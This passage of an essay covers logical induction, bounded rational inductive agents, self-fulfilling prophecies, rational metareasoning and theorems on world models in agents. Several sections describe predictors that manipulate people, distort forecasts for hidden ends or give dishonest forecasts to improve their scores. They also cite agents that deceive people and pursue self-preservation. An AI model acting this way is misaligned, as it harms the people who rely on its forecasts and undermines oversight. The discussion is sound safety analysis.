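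Oesterheld told Filan that a BRIA playing an exact copy of itself will learn to cooperate, since whenever it defects the copy does too. If the agents differ, a hypothesis may recommend defecting on days picked independently of the other agent's choice, for instance by looking at a pixel on the wall, and cooperation then breaks down. Some versions of the paper prove, under further assumptions, that BRIAs reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing only its own strategy. In Oesterheld's experiments the agents generally learned to defect, though their hypotheses were simple and not designed to coordinate. In 2023 he was still unsure whether cooperation could arise without finely tuned copies.

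### The two criteria side by side

| | Logical induction | Bounded inductive rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output | A price for every sentence | One choice and an estimate of its reward |
| Evidence | Sentences from the deductive process, whatever the prices were | The reward of the chosen option only |
| Challengers | Traders, who buy and sell shares | Hypotheses, which recommend options and promise rewards |
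| What counts | The trader's net worth in every plausible world | Reward minus promise, on days when the agent tests the hypothesis |
| Failure | Some efficient trader has limited losses and unlimited gains | The agent overestimates in the long run, or keeps rejecting higher promises without a bad enough record |
| Tolerated error | A finite gain for each trader | A total overestimate that may grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of days |
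| Daily computation | Search for prices that leave traders almost nothing to gain | Find the highest bid |

Unlike logical induction, the theory of choice needs rewards. Each day, a BRIA receives a number that measures how well it did. The agent doesn't need an internal utility function, but someone or something has to supply the scores.

The agent also has to follow a hypothesis to test it. A logical inductor can try out a bad trader with little effect on its prices, because a new trader starts with a tiny budget and can grow that budget if its bets are right. A decision can't be made in small amounts, since the agent either follows a hypothesis or doesn't. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of advice to exercise more. Someone who ignores that advice never finds out whether it was right, whereas an ignored forecast can still be checked later.

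For that reason a BRIA sometimes has to follow hypotheses that have done badly before. The theory limits the lost reward by letting such days become rare and by assuming that no reward is below 0. Exploration is still dangerous for an agent that might take an action it can't undo, because the theory scores that action only on the reward it brings that day.

BRIAs lose some of the guarantees of logical induction, including coherence in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could give BRIAs something similar. Filan suggested that good decisions ought to yield good beliefs, since one can offer an agent a choice between a hundred probabilities for a sentence and reward it for accuracy. Oesterheld replied that this works in theory but gives a weaker result. If the sentences are about fair coin tosses, a BRIA will choose ½ on nearly all days, but it will never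 stop occasionally trying every other answer.

The BRIA criterion also allows more error. Overestimating by 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would not disqualify an agent from being a BRIA, because the average of these errors still goes to zero. Errors of these sizes made Laplace's rule fail the logical induction criterion.

Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that explores pseudorandomly. But they don't want to make such exploration part of the definition of rationality, because an agent's environment may be able to predict its random choices.

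### Plans longer than a day

A BRIA does not plan. Filan asked Oesterheld how the theory might extend to agents who care about later rewards. Oesterheld suggested that hypotheses could bid for a discounted sum of future rewards, which the winner would receive gradually. He thought this would probably work but had not analysed it in detail. The difficulty he saw is that a hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan would have to bid less than the plan is worth, because a bad hypothesis might win the auction at step 50 and ruin the plan.

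*The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, an essay based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, credits the auction with solving the problem of untaken actions and then examines this difficulty. One remedy is to sell a series of actions as a single contract. But the rules must specify whether the owner of a contract has to sell it to anyone who offers more than the owner paid. If owners can refuse, a hypothesis that starts out rich can buy very long contracts cheaply and use the steady income to keep other hypotheses out.

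Requiring owners to sell creates a different problem. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3, which is 15 for heads and 5 for tails. The contract is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder pays 10 for it. If the coin lands heads, a "hyena" offers slightly more than 10 and takes a contract now worth 15. If it lands tails, the hyena stays away and the sensible bidder is left with 5. The sensible bidder gets about 7.50 on average. Bidding 7.50 instead doesn't help, because the hyena then needs to offer only a little over 7.50. Unless rival hyenas push up the price, the sensible bidder breaks even only by bidding 5, so the agent may pass up the best action for one worth 6.

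The sensible bidder could protect itself by bidding separately for heads and tails, but it would then have to track every chance event when it only needed to know the average. The essay also considers a separate prediction market that supplies accurate beliefs to the bidders. That market would have to be rewarded for beliefs that matter to the decision, and if its rewards depended too closely on the auction, it could again fail to learn about actions the agent doesn't take.

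## Predictions that affect what they predict

A prediction can change what happens, just as a choice can. A logical inductor's prices can have this effect because LIA, the algorithm that computes them, is a program, and a theory such as Peano arithmetic can describe what any program does. A logical inductor therefore has to price sentences about its own prices, and whether some of those sentences are true depends on the price it sets.

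### Knowing one's own prices

Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be sentences that an efficient program writes out. Suppose that on each day n you ask the inductor whether its price for φ_n that day is between 70 and 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns to answer correctly. For any efficiently computable margins δ_n that shrink to zero, there are errors ε_n, also shrinking to zero, such that:

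- if P_n(φ_n) is between 0.7 + δ_n and 0.8 − δ_n, the price of the claim is above 1 − ε_n;
- if P_n(φ_n) is outside the range from 0.7 − δ_n to 0.8 + δ_n, the price of the claim is below ε_n.

Anyone can check such a claim later by running the inductor's program, so the deductive process eventually settles it. A trader's order can depend on today's price of φ_n, so if the claim's price stayed low on days when the claim was clearly true, a trader could keep buying it on those days and exploit the market. The margins are necessary because traders' orders vary continuously with prices, so no trader can switch abruptly at 70 cents.

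The inductor's prices also come to agree with what it expects its later prices to be:

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n(P_f(n)(φ_n)),

where f(n) is a later day, such as 2n, and ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero. If the inductor kept pricing sentences at 40 cents while expecting to price them at 60 cents later, a trader could buy now and sell then.

A related theorem shows that the inductor treats its later prices as reliable. In the long run, it assigns φ a probability of at least 0.95 on the assumption that it will later price φ above 95 cents, even if φ looks unlikely today.

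This trust has a sensible exception. Let φ be the sentence "the price of φ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". φ is false if that price is exactly 50 cents, so the inductor's probability for φ conditional on that price is close to zero. Its probability for φ conditional on the price being extremely close to 50 cents is about ½.

### A sentence that is true if it looks unlikely

Such a sentence can also be about today's price. The earlier sentence χ, for example, is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if there is a new sentence χ_n of this kind each day, a logical inductor's price for χ_n on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows.

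Suppose a trader orders 0.5 − p shares of χ_n when the price is p dollars, and the deductive process settles each sentence the next day. At 40 cents the trader buys 0.1 shares, χ_n is true, and it gains 6 cents. At 60 cents it sells 0.1 shares, χ_n is false, and it again gains 6 cents. It always gains at least half the gap between the price and 50 cents, and it never has more than 6.25 cents at risk. If the daily gaps added up to an infinite total, the trader would exploit the market, so the price has to approach 50 cents.

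However, the price can't be exactly 50 cents every day. Every χ_n would then be false, and a trader could gain 50 cents a day by selling one share of each. The price has to be just below 50 cents on some days and just above it on others, so close that no efficient trader can tell which days are which.

The theorem holds for any threshold between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80% and the claim becomes false, but if you become confident that it is false, your probability falls below 80% and the claim becomes true. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell what the scanner will show.

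### A sentence that is true if it looks likely

The reversed sentence σ_n is true if and only if its price P_n(σ_n) is above 50 cents. A price of 90 cents makes σ_n true and a price of 10 cents makes it false, so a confident prediction in either direction is correct.

A trader who has noticed this orders p − 0.5 shares at price p. Three prices pass the test that MarketMaker uses to set LIA's prices:

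- At $1, the trader buys half a share, which can't be worth more than it cost.
- At $0, the trader sells half a share for nothing.
- At 50 cents, the trader orders nothing.

Other traders will buy shares that are almost free, so actual prices stay slightly away from $0 and $1. The logical induction criterion allows prices that approach either $0 or $1. It also allows prices that hover around 50 cents, if no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on. The choice can differ from day to day.

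MarketMaker accepts the first price that passes its test, so the order in which it tries prices determines whether σ_n is true. That order is arbitrary, so LIA's construction gives no reason to prefer either outcome.

Traders can also affect the outcome. Suppose a second trader tries to push the price up by ordering 0.6 shares whatever the price. The combined order is p + 0.1 shares, which is always positive, so only prices at or very near $1 pass. The second trader loses nothing, because it pays $1 for shares that turn out to be worth $1. A trader like this lost its whole budget within two days when it pushed up the price of an ordinary false sentence, but it can push up the price of σ_n indefinitely because doing so makes the sentence true.

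This works only if the second trader has enough money. If it ordered only 0.1 shares, the combined order would be p − 0.4. Prices of $0, 40 cents and $1 would all pass, and the search order would again determine the price.

A trader can also profit from steering the price. Suppose σ_n costs 50 cents one day because nobody knows whether its price will rise or fall. If the trader buys 10 shares and pushes the price to $1 the next day, the trader gains $5. Whoever sold those shares has an incentive to push the price down, so the outcome depends on who can place the larger order.

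The criterion doesn't allow unlimited profits of this kind. If one side wins predictably, the price the day before will come to reflect this, leaving no more money to make. But the winning side can keep deciding whether σ_n is true. The cap on traders' gains, which limits the damage a trader can do to ordinary prices, doesn't prevent this.

### Predictors that are among their own hypotheses

Solomonoff's ideal predictor has more trouble with a world that reacts to its forecasts. It considers only computable patterns, but no program can compute its forecasts, so a pattern that depends on them may not be among its hypotheses. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a version without this limitation.

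An oracle in this sense is an imaginary device that programs can consult. You give it a program, the bits so far and a number p, and ask whether the program will output 1 next with a probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. A reflective oracle answers "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

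The oracle's random answers avoid a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the probability were above ½, the oracle would answer "yes" and the program would always output 0. If it were below ½, the program would always output 1. The only consistent probability is ½, with the oracle answering "yes" half the time. A logical inductor's prices for χ_n approximate this solution.

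A program that does what the oracle predicts is like σ_n. Probabilities of 0, ½ and 1 are all consistent. Kusum's theory starts from one fixed reflective oracle, so the choice of oracle determines the probability before any predicting begins.

With a reflective oracle, the ideal predictor is one of its own hypotheses, and other hypotheses can use its forecasts. Kusum illustrates the benefit with a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no particular rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had proved that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this pattern. If someone chooses the odd bits by looking at the predictor's forecasts, its probability for the correct even bit can be well below 1 infinitely often.

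The reflective predictor does learn the rule for the even bits. One of its hypotheses predicts the even bits by the rule and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd bits, so the two have the same loss on the odd bits. The predictor's total log loss can exceed the hypothesis's by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the rule's description. The predictor's probability for the correct even bit must therefore approach 1, no matter how the odd bits are chosen.

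Kusum's bound also limits the number of bad forecasts. If the description of the rule and a constant in the theorem total 100 bits, the predictor can be off by more than 10 percentage points on at most about 3,500 even bits. These errors can come at any time. The logical induction criterion doesn't specify a maximum number of such errors.

Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, including sequences that react to its forecasts. But nothing in the proofs implies that it favours one self-confirming forecast over another.

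### When people act on forecasts

Outside mathematics, forecasts affect events because people read them. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy roughly as a prediction that makes itself true. They defend the common suspicion of such predictions, even though it is hard to fault a prediction that comes true.

Suppose that each week an inductor prices the claim that a particular small bank will fail this year, with a different bank each week. If the price is above 50 cents, customers empty their accounts, which always ruins the bank. Otherwise they leave their money where it is, and one bank in ten fails anyway. A price of 10 cents is then correct on average, and so is a price near $1. These claims have the same structure as σ_n, and whatever determines which of the two prices the inductor gives also largely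 determines whether the bank survives.

Sempere (2020), in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, quotes an analysis of election polls that makes a similar point. At least one possible forecast would always come true without changing the winner, but others might come true and change the winner. For example, suppose a candidate would get 51% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. A forecast of 53% would encourage her supporters and raise her share by two points, while a forecast of 47% would discourage them and lower her share by four. Either forecast would come true if published, but she would lose after the second.

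Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, shows in *Predicting perverse donors* how far a self-confirming prediction can be from what would otherwise have happened. A donor has written you a cheque for £1,000,000 and could give up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks you to predict the amount, and then gives £1 less than you predict. The only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than you predict, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Neither result depends on the amount of the original cheque or the size of the adjustment, which could be a penny.

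A predictor that learns from experience could reach zero without anyone intending it. Suppose the first donor gives repeatedly and the predictor always predicts the amount of the last gift. It predicts £1,000,000 and you get £999,999, so it predicts £999,999 and you get £999,998. After a million rounds you get nothing, though no prediction was wrong by more than £1.

A self-confirming prediction always exists if the outcome varies continuously with the prediction and stays within a fixed range. Without continuity there may be none. For example, if the donor adds £1 to your prediction but gives nothing when you predict more than £1,999,999, every prediction is wrong. Allowing small errors doesn't help much, because if any prediction within £1 counts as accurate, every amount from zero to £2,000,000 is acceptable and the original cheque still has no influence.

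Armstrong accepts that few donors behave like this, and that most real outcomes aren't very sensitive to predictions. He worries more about predictions that suggest a new course of action. If a trusted AI predicts that a company will make no profit next year, the owner may close it, which confirms the prediction. If the AI predicts a profit of ten times the company's present value, the owner may look for a risky project that could earn that much and put all the company's money into it.

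In Armstrong's strangest example, the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. Read as letters of the alphabet, the digits spell "SUPERINT", a hint to build a superintelligence, which then makes the prediction come true. The AI could give this answer without wanting a superintelligence. It would only need to find that predicting this number makes the number correct. Whether a real predictor would find such answers depends on how well it can search for them. One commenter argued that a simple sequence predictor couldn't, because its past data would contain nothing like them. Armstrong replied that it might learn to manipulate people gradually, starting with ordinary predictions that affect behaviour slightly.

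### Bettors who cause what they bet on

Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a forecasting system built only to be accurate. Sempere identifies four problems in the story. One is self-fulfilling prophecy, as when stocks rise because the system predicts that they will. Another is that the system may push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, however unpleasant.

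The third concerns prediction markets and works in the opposite direction. Someone who can cause an unlikely event has an incentive to bet on it cheaply and then make it happen. In the story's example, the head of a large company could bet against it and then deliberately ruin it. This risk is one reason for laws against insider trading.

Fourth, part of the system may become an agent. In the story, a cluster of connections inside the machine thinks strategically. The learning algorithm keeps it because its predictions are useful, though it sometimes distorts them for its own ends. A goal-directed trader inside LIA could do the same, and with sentences like σ_n it wouldn't have to give up accuracy.

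Sempere collects real cases, some of them speculative. An unknown polling firm published a fake survey showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day, the price of a bet on her re-election on the market PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then recovered to 70. Someone who had bet against her beforehand could have profited, though a political scientist who followed the case thought the main motive was to fool the press. Kid Rock later said he would take a hard look at running, so the survey may have nearly led him to run.

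Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. A 2014 projection put Ebola cases at 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody intervened. The actual number was far lower, partly because the projection helped to prompt the international response. Such a forecast is closer to χ_n than to σ_n.

Only some of this applies to a logical inductor. Its traders can't bankrupt a company or publish a fake poll, because they only place orders. Their orders affect the world only if somebody acts on the prices, as the bank's customers do. A trader that held shares in the bank's failure could then gain by pushing the price above 50 cents, even if it had no model of what a bank is.

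### Actions as beliefs that come true

The 2026 essay that treats the order of LIA's traders as a built-in preference also proposes that this feedback is the basis of agency. Suppose a predictor's beliefs control a robot arm, which rises at noon whenever the price of "the arm will rise at noon" is above 50 cents. An accurate predictor will learn that some of its beliefs come true because it holds them, and the essay calls those beliefs actions.

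It then defines a goal as a statement that the predictor considers likely and whose likelihood depends on the predictor's beliefs about its actions. If the predictor expects a cup to be on the shelf at one minute past noon, and this will happen only if the arm rises, an observer can guess that the predictor will expect the arm to rise. The cup being on the shelf is therefore a goal, even if no utility function involves cups. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an essay by the same writer, applies a similar idea to language models, treating the text they produce and its consequences as actions that connect the models' predictions to their environment.

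The definition of an action is too broad, as its writer admits. It would count the bank's failure as one of the inductor's actions, since the bank fails when the inductor predicts that it will. The writer hopes to exclude such cases by drawing a boundary between an agent and its surroundings.

The writer also sees a deeper difficulty. In the writer's view, choosing an action is the same process as working out what one will do, and it feels like a choice only because one doesn't yet know the answer. But a logical inductor's beliefs settle down over time, so as its reasoning improves, it becomes less uncertain about itself and loses its agency. The writer looks for a possible solution in an earlier theory of self-referential probabilities, in which a reasoner always keeps an infinitesimal uncertainty about its own beliefs.

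The difficulty may be less serious than it seems, because convergence concerns the price of a single sentence, and each day there is a new sentence about whether the robot raises its arm. LIA's choice among self-confirming prices on day n can depend on a calculation that no efficient trader could do in advance, so the inductor may remain unsure today about what it will do tomorrow, however long it has been running. But this uncertainty would not give it any reason to prefer one action to another. In the robot example, raising the arm and leaving it down are both self-confirming, and the proposal's definition of a goal only describes whichever one happens.

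### Where the preference comes from

Three predictors with the same standard of accuracy can treat the bank differently. The logical inductor can settle on either of the two accurate prices, as it can with σ_n.

Suppose a second system tries out various forecasts, measures the Brier score of each and keeps the one with the lowest score. When it forecasts 10%, one bank in ten fails and the system can't tell which, so its expected score is 0.09. When it forecasts 100%, this causes a run and the bank always fails, so its score is a perfect 0. The system therefore learns to forecast 100%, which ruins banks. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns of the same incentive for an oracle in a different sense, an AI that only answers questions. Evaluating such an AI on accuracy rewards it for making the world more predictable.

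A system trained to minimize its expected Brier score can learn to give dishonest forecasts. Suppose the chance of some event is 10% plus 0.6 times the forecast. The self-confirming forecast is 25%, since 10% + 0.6 × 25% = 25%, and its expected Brier score is 0.1875. A forecast of zero lowers the chance to 10% and the expected score to 0.1. The system will therefore learn to forecast zero, even though the event then happens one time in ten. A logical inductor would settle on 25%, because at a price of zero traders could keep buying shares that pay off a tenth of the time.

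The difference lies in how each system learns. The inductor's traders gain or lose according to how a price compares with what happened at that price. The second system compares what happens after different forecasts, which is how an agent learns which action to take. A predictor steers events when its forecasts affect them and something selects forecasts by their results. The inductor meets the first condition but mostly not the second, though a trader with enough money can supply it. A goal of accuracy doesn't by itself make a predictor steer events.

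A third system instead changes the connection between the forecast and the events it predicts. A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested asking for a counterfactual prediction of what would happen if the AI gave no forecast. To train such a system, you could withhold its forecast from everyone on a randomly chosen tenth of occasions and score it only on those. The forecast can't affect events on those occasions, so the system has nothing to gain from causing a run. It learns to forecast 10% for the bank and £1,000,000 for the donor.

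This method predicts how likely an event would be if there were no forecast, which can differ from how likely it is once people read the forecast. If the event's chance is 10% without a forecast, the system forecasts 10%, even if the chance rises to 16% after people read that forecast. The method also depends on people behaving normally when the forecast is missing, which a bank's customers may not do once they have come to rely on it.

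## Whether prediction needs choice, and choice needs prediction

A predictor with limited time can't carry out every calculation that might improve its forecasts, so it has to choose among them, and choosing well seems to require a goal. An agent, in turn, seems to need accurate predictions to choose coherently. If both claims were right, no reasoner with finite resources could predict ideally without being an agent, or choose coherently without predicting.

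### What a calculation is worth

A bet on a remote digit of pi illustrates Savage's complaint about the cost of thinking in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Suppose someone will either sell you or buy from you, for 10 cents, one share that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If you knew the digit, you would gain 90 cents by buying when it is a 7, which happens one time in ten, and 10 cents by selling otherwise, for an average gain of 18 cents. If you don't know the digit, you gain nothing on average, so a calculation that costs 20 cents is not worth doing.

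*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the general treatment of this problem to 1968, when Matheson proposed choosing calculations by how much they should improve a decision. He borrowed from a theory of how much it is worth paying for information. I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea for deciding which lines of play a chess program should search. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a theory called rational metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do. In their definition, as given in *Learning to select computations* (2017), the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the quality of the decision if the agent performs it and continues in the best way, minus the cost of the computations involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

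In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent has three possible actions:

- Action 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, so it is worth 0 on average.
- Action 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, so it is worth 1 on average.
- Action 3 has a known value.

For a cost of 0.2 each, the agent can find out exactly what action 1 or action 2 is worth.

If action 3 is worth very little, an agent that does no computing takes action 2 and expects 1. If it first examines action 1, half the time it finds 1.5 and switches, and otherwise it stays with action 2. That averages 1.25, or 1.05 after subtracting 0.2 for the computation, so the computation is worth 0.05. Examining only action 2 would lose 0.2, because the agent would take action 2 even if it found 0.25, which is still better than the average of action 1. Examining action 2 first gains 0.0125, but only if the agent then examines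 action 1 whenever action 2 turns out to be worth 0.25.

If action 3 is worth 1, the order reverses. The agent can now fall back on action 3 if action 2 turns out to be worth less, so starting with action 2 has a value of 0.2, compared with about 0.14 for starting with action 1. If action 3 is worth 2, no discovery about the other two could change the choice, so the agent should act at once. The agent has the same uncertainty about actions 1 and 2 in all three cases, so the value of a computation depends on the decision it is used for.

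Hay and colleagues prove that an agent that computes optimally performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. For the digit of pi, at 1 cent a step, that is an average of at most 18 steps, but a particular run can go on much longer. Suppose an agent is simulating an action that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. One success and one failure cancel out and leave the agent as unsure as before, so if simulating was worth the cost at the start, it is worth the cost again. An agent can therefore spend more on a decision than the decision is worth without making a mistake at any step.

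Choosing the best series of computations is itself a computation, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that doing so optimally is intractable. Practical systems approximate it, often by checking only whether one more computation would be worthwhile on its own. This rule tends to stop too early because changing a decision often takes more than one discovery. In the example, it would assign examining action 2 a value of −0.2, when the true value is 0.0125.

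### How LIA avoids choosing

LIA cannot aim its thinking at a particular question. Garrabrant and colleagues include this ability in a requirement they call "Decision Rationality", which also covers knowing when to stop thinking because the right choice is clear. They acknowledge that the requirement blurs the line between reasoning and decision-making.

LIA doesn't need to choose which calculations to perform, because its days have no time limit. It never has to leave a calculation out, and it eventually includes every efficient trader. Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control* assumes instead that an agent can't perform all the relevant computations and so needs a strategy for choosing among them.

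A reasoner with a deadline can't copy LIA, but it doesn't need a goal either. It could follow a fixed timetable, such as an hour for each of 24 questions, without ever comparing one use of its time with another. This would waste a lot of time on questions that are nearly settled or too hard for it. A limited predictor therefore needs a standard of value only to use its resources well.

Accuracy alone does not determine which question a predictor should work on first. Suppose a predictor has time to settle one of two claims, and its goal is to minimize its Brier score, the squared-error measure used earlier for forecasts. It gives the first claim a probability of 50% and the second 99%. Settling the first would improve its score by 0.25 on average, and settling the second by only 0.0099. If the two questions count equally, it should work on the first. If errors on the second matter a hundred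 times as much, settling the second would improve the weighted score by 0.99, so it should come first. Accuracy does not supply these weights, but a user could, and then the predictor would need no preferences of its own about the world.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, in what they call a purely speculative proposal, that a separate program could direct the computing and consult a partly trained logical inductor about which mathematical facts are likely to be related. Sometimes the program would decide that the best use of computing time was to train the inductor further. The program would make these choices, while the inductor would still only set prices.

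### Whether the goal stays internal

One answer to the claim that prediction needs a goal is that this goal covers only the system's own thinking. *Learning to select computations* formalises this with a model whose states are the agent's beliefs and whose actions are computations with no external effects. A program that chooses which chess moves to analyse has a goal in this sense, and it can pursue it fully without moving a piece.

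Thinking is also safer than acting. Hay and colleagues contrast simulation with bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and gets a real payoff each time. Because each payoff is real, methods designed for bandit problems sensibly tend to avoid options that look bad. But simulating a terrible move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. The agents that explored at random could test an action only by taking it, whereas a system with an accurate simulator can examine a disastrous action without risk.

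The other answer is that a goal used to choose computations tends to extend to actions in the outside world. The value of a computation depends on how much it improves a decision, and a measurement, a purchase of data or an experiment can have value by the same standard. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies Russell and Wefald's principle to software agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. It notes that the steps it weighs "are not all purely internal computations", since getting an observation may mean acting on the environment, and one tool may both return information and carry out actions.

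The same standard also puts a value on computing power. In the example with three actions, suppose action 3 is worth very little and a faster machine cuts the cost of each computation from 0.2 to 0.02. Examining the second action is then worthwhile in more cases, and the agent's expected value from the decision rises from 1.05 to about 1.28. If it faces such a decision every day, it should be willing to pay up to 0.23 a day for the machine. An agent with completely different goals would want the machine for the same reason.

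Both answers apply the same rule to different lists of options. The rule ranks the options on the list but can't add to it. A system that can only reorder its own calculations will not buy a computer, however much one would help, so a predictor's goal can stay internal if its designers keep the list short. But they have a reason to lengthen it, because letting the system request data or use tools will often improve its forecasts. Some of those actions may change the events it is predicting, as a published forecast can.

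### Coherent choices from false beliefs

The claim that coherent choice requires good prediction is easier to refute. Suppose a shopkeeper gives rain a 90% chance every day, though it rains on only one day in ten. She values every dollar equally. Each morning she can buy a box of umbrellas for $8, which she will sell for $10 if it rains and throw away if it doesn't. By her own probabilities the box is worth $9, so she buys it. After a hundred days she has spent $800 and taken in about $100.

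She is still instrumentally coherent, because all her choices fit one utility function and one set of probabilities. The wholesaler's profit from her depends on the weather, so she is not being money-pumped. A money pump would leave her worse off for certain, and on any given day the umbrellas might sell. Keeping records doesn't help her if she treats the days as independent, with a known chance of rain, like the reasoner who kept pricing an always-heads coin at 50 cents. Her prices also fail the logical induction criterion, since a trader who sold one share in rain each day at her price would gain about 80 cents a day on average.

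Maher relied on theorems that fit a utility function and a set of beliefs to an agent's choices, but these theorems don't show that the agent has learned anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the fitted beliefs need not match the world. It may even be possible to fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts purely at random.

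The shopkeeper lacks instrumental efficiency. Anyone with a rain gauge can see that she would make more money if she stopped buying umbrellas. Arbital notes that an efficient agent must be able to conceive of any useful strategy that a human could. The shopkeeper can conceive of this one, but her forecasts make it look worse than her current plan. So success seems to need prediction even though coherence doesn't, which raises the question of whether an agent could succeed through good habits alone.

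### What competence across many goals requires

Some researchers have thought that an agent could choose without predicting. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from an agent that only reacts to what it perceives. A theorem published by Conant and Ashby in 1970 is supposed to show the opposite, that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem establishes much less, since by its standard even an agent that takes the same action in every state has a model.

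Their own theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a series of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such series. The agent counts as competent if, whichever of these goals it is given, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, its chance must be at least 90% of the best possible.

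Richens and colleagues show how to calculate the probabilities that govern the environment from only the choices such an agent makes. Their method gives the agent either-or goals and observes which alternative it pursues. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 30% of the time. You ask it to press the button ten times and have the door open either at most k times or more than k times. Its first move commits it to one alternative, and a perfect robot will pursue whichever is more likely. As you raise k, the robot switches to "at most k" when k reaches 3, so the chance of the door opening must be between about 26% and 35%. With a hundred presses, it switches at 30, which narrows the range to between 29.6% and 30.6%.

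For imperfect agents the theorem limits the error. If P is the true probability of some transition, the estimate satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition happens half the time and the agent is at least 90% as good as a perfect one on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate of the transition's probability is off by at most 7.5 percentage points. On goals of up to 1,001 steps, the limit falls to 2.4 points. An agent only 10% as good as a perfect one on goals of that length still gives an estimate within about 7 points, so being even slightly good at very long tasks implies a fairly accurate model of such transitions. But for a transition with a probability of 0.1%, the limit at 101 steps and 90% competence is about 0.5 points, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned how likely a rare accident is.

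The theorem does not cover agents that care only about what happens next. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every immediate goal whatever the probability of a given transition, so nothing about that probability can be inferred from its choices. This matters for bounded rational inductive agents, which try only to get the highest reward today. The theory of these agents gives no reason to expect them to model how one day leads to another.

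In an experiment, the researchers generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on progressively longer records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on perfect consistency across goals, though the environment was tiny.

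The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent sees the full state of the environment, that the probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and requires competence only at goals made from two alternatives. The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds, but not that it is coherent.

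Richens and colleagues prove that an agent "contains" a model in the sense that its behaviour encodes one. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. An enormous table listing a good action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, since someone could calculate the probabilities from it. The model may also cover much less than a logical inductor's prices do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a model need only capture selected properties relevant to its purpose.

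A variation on the theorem covers agents like the shopkeeper, who are competent by the standard of their own beliefs but not necessarily in the real world. The same method recovers those beliefs. Applied to a shopkeeper who could pursue enough different goals, it would return a 90% chance of rain. So consistent choices over many goals reveal an agent's model of the world, but only success in the world shows that the model is accurate.

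### Building predictors without agency

Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two older results. Planning methods start from a model and a goal and work out how to act, so anyone with an accurate model of an environment can build an agent by adding only a goal and enough computing power to plan. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a model and an agent's behaviour and works out the agent's goal, at least in part. The new theorem recovers the model from an agent's behaviour and goals.

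This affects a proposal in AI safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that leading AI companies are taking unnecessary risks by building general-purpose agents. They cite experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals that no operator had specified, such as self-preservation. They propose instead a "Scientist AI", a system without agency that would help human researchers and act as a guardrail on agents that others build.

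Critics of such proposals expect tools to turn into agents. Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, argued in 2016 that people will prefer systems that complete tasks to systems that only give advice. He also argued that a system that can choose its own calculations, data and experiments will come to predict better than one that cannot.

The first of these arguments is about what people will build. If a company connects a predictor to a planning program, the combination is an agent, but the predictor inside it may be unchanged. The second argument is that the goal spreads outwards, and it is stronger for some questions than for others. A logical inductor can't choose its evidence, but it learns every pattern that an efficient trader could bet on, so in the long run choosing its own calculations would not improve its predictions of those patterns. For other questions, passive evidence may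 never arrive. For example, a predictor can't learn what the $10 bill is worth by watching an agent that never takes it.

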